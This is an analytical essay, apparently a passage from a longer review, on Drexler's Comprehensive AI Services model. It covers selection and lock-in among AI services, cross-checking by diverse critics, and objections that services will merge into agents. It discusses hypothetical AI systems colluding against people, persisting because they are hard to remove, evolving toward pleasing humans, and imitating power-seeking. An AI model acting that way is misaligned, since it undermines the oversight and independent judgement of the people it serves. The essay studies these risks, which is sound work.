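Drexler identifies the tendencies of a world of AI services, but his account of tropisms doesn't explain how fast these tendencies would grow, whether they would build on one another, or what would make them level off. Explaining this would require an account of heredity, cumulative selection and lock-in. Drexler includes parts of such an account elsewhere in his report, but he uses them to make other points.

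Drexler's table lists the copying of models and their parameters as a way that heredity in AI differs from heredity in living things. But copying a file also preserves traits much more accurately than reproduction does. He also describes how reinforcement-learning algorithms compete for developers' approval. Developers keep, modify, discard or publish an algorithm according to its performance, novelty and promise. This amounts to selection with inherited variation, but he mentions it to show that the algorithms don't themselves seek reward.

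The discussion of tropisms explains why a useful service survives today, but it doesn't address what services would be like after a hundred rounds of cumulative selection, with developers building each round on the survivors of the last.

Without an account of lock-in, Drexler's first tropism is incomplete. He says that AI systems can best avoid being scrapped by being valuable and not disrupting their own operation, but a service can also avoid being scrapped because it is too difficult to remove.

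One of Drexler's own arguments suggests why some services would become hard to challenge. He points out that developers can combine the experience of many copies of a system, so the time needed to collect a given amount of experience falls in proportion to the number of copies. His example is Tesla, which was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete with cars that learned from the whole fleet's.

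The same arithmetic applies to competing services. Suppose two translation apps each handle ten requests per user a day. An app with a million users would collect a billion requests in 100 days, while a rival with 100,000 users would need 1,000 days. If the extra experience makes translations better, the larger app improves sooner and attracts still more users, which is the kind of increasing return that Arthur modelled. If a billion requests are more than enough to learn from, the larger app's advantage is much smaller.

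These omissions barely weaken Drexler's main argument, which is that general intelligence doesn't require a single general agent. They matter much more for predicting where influence will end up, because his list of tropisms is compatible with both a market shared by a thousand services and one in which a single service has nearly the whole market.

### Can people keep control of the criteria?

Drexler's best defence is that developers don't need a complete theory of selection to control it. They decide what to measure and which versions to keep. If they find that services are becoming hard to leave, they can start selecting for ones that are easy to leave. This works only as well as their measurements, and only if developers want the change.

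The structure of AI services could help, because developers can test and replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Drexler also expects harmful interactions between services to be common enough for researchers to become familiar with them. People would then learn from small failures, rather than face a powerful hostile agent as their first problem. But this requires someone to notice the failures, and a company that grows slightly more dependent on its planning service each month may never experience anything it would call a failure.

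The other part of the defence is that AI services can check one another. A customer might ask several systems for proposals and several others to criticise them. Drexler answers the common objection that highly intelligent systems would secretly cooperate against people by arguing that such collusion is fragile. It is hardest among many systems with different histories and objectives, each making a single decision with little knowledge of the others. Customers have good reasons to use such a mix of systems anyway, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers.

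Such critics could catch honest mistakes too. If each has a 50% chance of noticing that a piece of advice is misleading, five independent critics will all miss it about 3% of the time. But if all five have exactly the same blind spots, they will miss it 50% of the time.

Selection can weaken this safeguard because it tends to reduce variety. If one model wins most of the market, many proposals and criticisms will come from that model or its descendants. In the discussion under Shah's summary, one commenter imagined a language model that supported text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator, which all sent it information about their errors. Shah thought the main difficulty would be that people could no longer easily interpret the services' shared representation. The services might also come to make the same mistakes.

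Customers or regulators could counteract this by insisting on critics with different training and different makers. The best model for writing proposals may often also be the best at criticising them, so customers or regulators would have to keep insisting even when it meant using a weaker critic.

Comprehensive AI services could also include services that help customers switch suppliers. The law firm in the earlier example could save €500 a month by switching, but moving would cost €6,000. If an AI migration service could transfer the files and retrain the staff for €600, the move would pay for itself in a little over five weeks, so the firm could benefit even if its new supplier stayed ahead for only seven weeks. Drexler's framework could therefore remedy some kinds of lock-in, though a migration service could not quickly replace the interpreters a city has lost.

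### Would agents replace services?

Critics of Drexler have mostly doubted that services would stay separate and bounded. Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, and hard to combine weak ones into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo accepted that AI services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a general superhuman agent. But he doubted that people could divide every complex task into parts. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It isn't obvious how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. If many services need the same abilities, it may also be more efficient to put those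 abilities into one system.

Ngo also expected competition to remove people from the process. A company has little reason to employ a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on the way another AI carries it out. The company's separate AI services might then merge into a single decision-making system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

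This shows what depends on Drexler's prediction that leaders will keep their authority, but it doesn't contradict that prediction. The pressure on leaders will be strongest where their decisions visibly cost money. A founder who owns the company may be more willing to tolerate that cost than impatient shareholders.

Gwern Branwen made a related argument in 2016, that AI tools would tend to become agents. A tool that has to wait for a person to approve each action is slower than an agent that acts on its own. Agents could also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to investigate and which calculations to make. If he is right, the market will select agents over tools even if every buyer would have felt safer with a tool.

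Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. In vision and language, systems that learned a whole task at once had overtaken systems that engineers had assembled from separate parts. He therefore expected services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power and data increased. He may have disagreed less with Drexler about whether the integrated systems would have long-term goals, because he thought it reasonable to expect them to stay specialised in bounded tasks.

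Drexler replied to Shah by email that integrated agents look simpler and more efficient only because their complexity is hidden inside a box. They still have to do everything the separate services do.

Another participant, Wei Dai, asked why somebody couldn't build an agent from Drexler's services by connecting one that makes plans to one that carries them out, then giving the combination access to the internet. Shah thought this would be safer than an agent trained as a single system, because people could inspect each plan before it was carried out. Dai worried that someone in a hurry would leave out the part that makes plans readable to people. Drexler himself had written that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

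Language models provide evidence for both sides. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems. Instead, a single general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, which fits Ngo's argument about shared abilities. But developers still adapt general models to particular jobs, so a model can have general abilities without having a general goal.

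Drexler also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. A set of services might serve the whole economy just as well as general agents, but someone who only wants to get rich may prefer one agent that they can tell to make money.

### What Drexler has changed

Drexler gave selection a larger role when he reconsidered his report in 2023. He still thought that optimisation would make individual AI systems use fewer resources, but he added that more capable systems create more demand. Suppose each new version of a service needs half as much computing power per request, and people make five times as many requests. Total computing use then rises to 2.5 times its previous level. Pressure for efficiency can therefore increase the total resources a service uses while reducing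 the amount it needs for each request.

He also wrote that Darwinian pressures bring out agent-like tendencies over evolutionary time, and that AI can evolve quickly. In 2019 he had presented this mostly as a possibility for researchers to study.

Drexler (2025) centred his argument in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* on selection, which he said determines what survives and therefore what exists. Evolution selects whole organisms that have to maintain themselves, while AI developers select parameters, architectures, training methods and data according to how well the resulting systems perform. A system's own persistence isn't among the objectives, so he doesn't expect a drive to survive to appear by default.

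He compared the process to breeding domestic animals. His main worry is now that AI will evolve towards "pleasing humans", with catastrophic effects on people's judgement, abilities, values and control over their lives. He cites social media algorithms as an example of systems that cause harm by succeeding at what people selected them to do.

The 2019 report listed appealing but harmful AI as one of several risks. Dai complained at the time that it gave only three short paragraphs to what he called human safety problems, which include the ways AI could worsen people's own weaknesses. The 2025 essay partly addresses this complaint.

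Drexler also describes a danger that has little to do with selection. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to survive and gain power, so they can imitate such behaviour when something in their situation prompts it. He calls the resulting risks "contingent" because they depend on particular conditions and design choices, and contrasts them with the drives that are fundamental to organisms. In a note he lists other sources of contingent agency and warns ("beware!") that the worst is economic pressure on companies and their AI.

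Selection for persistence deserves more than a brief mention, because it can happen even if persistence is nobody's objective. Suppose a market has 100 services, all trained purely for performance, and 50 are easy to remove while 50 are hard to remove. Each year, customers abandon 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. After five years, about 8 of the first group and 30 of the second remain, so hard-to-remove services have gone from half of the market's services to more than three-quarters.

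Drexler also notes that AI developers can immediately adopt and combine one another's published ideas, whereas bats could never copy the wings that birds evolved. This is another difference from biology that could make selection stronger. Both good safety methods and effective methods of stopping customers from leaving can spread this way.

Drexler proposes organising AI the way large human organisations already work. Some systems would suggest plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out bounded tasks, and others would monitor the results. He claims only that this reduces some risks. It could help an organisation control the AI it has already bought, but it doesn't determine which services organisations buy or whether they can later stop using them. Drexler left the wider effects of selection for future work, including why giving people what they want could be catastrophic.
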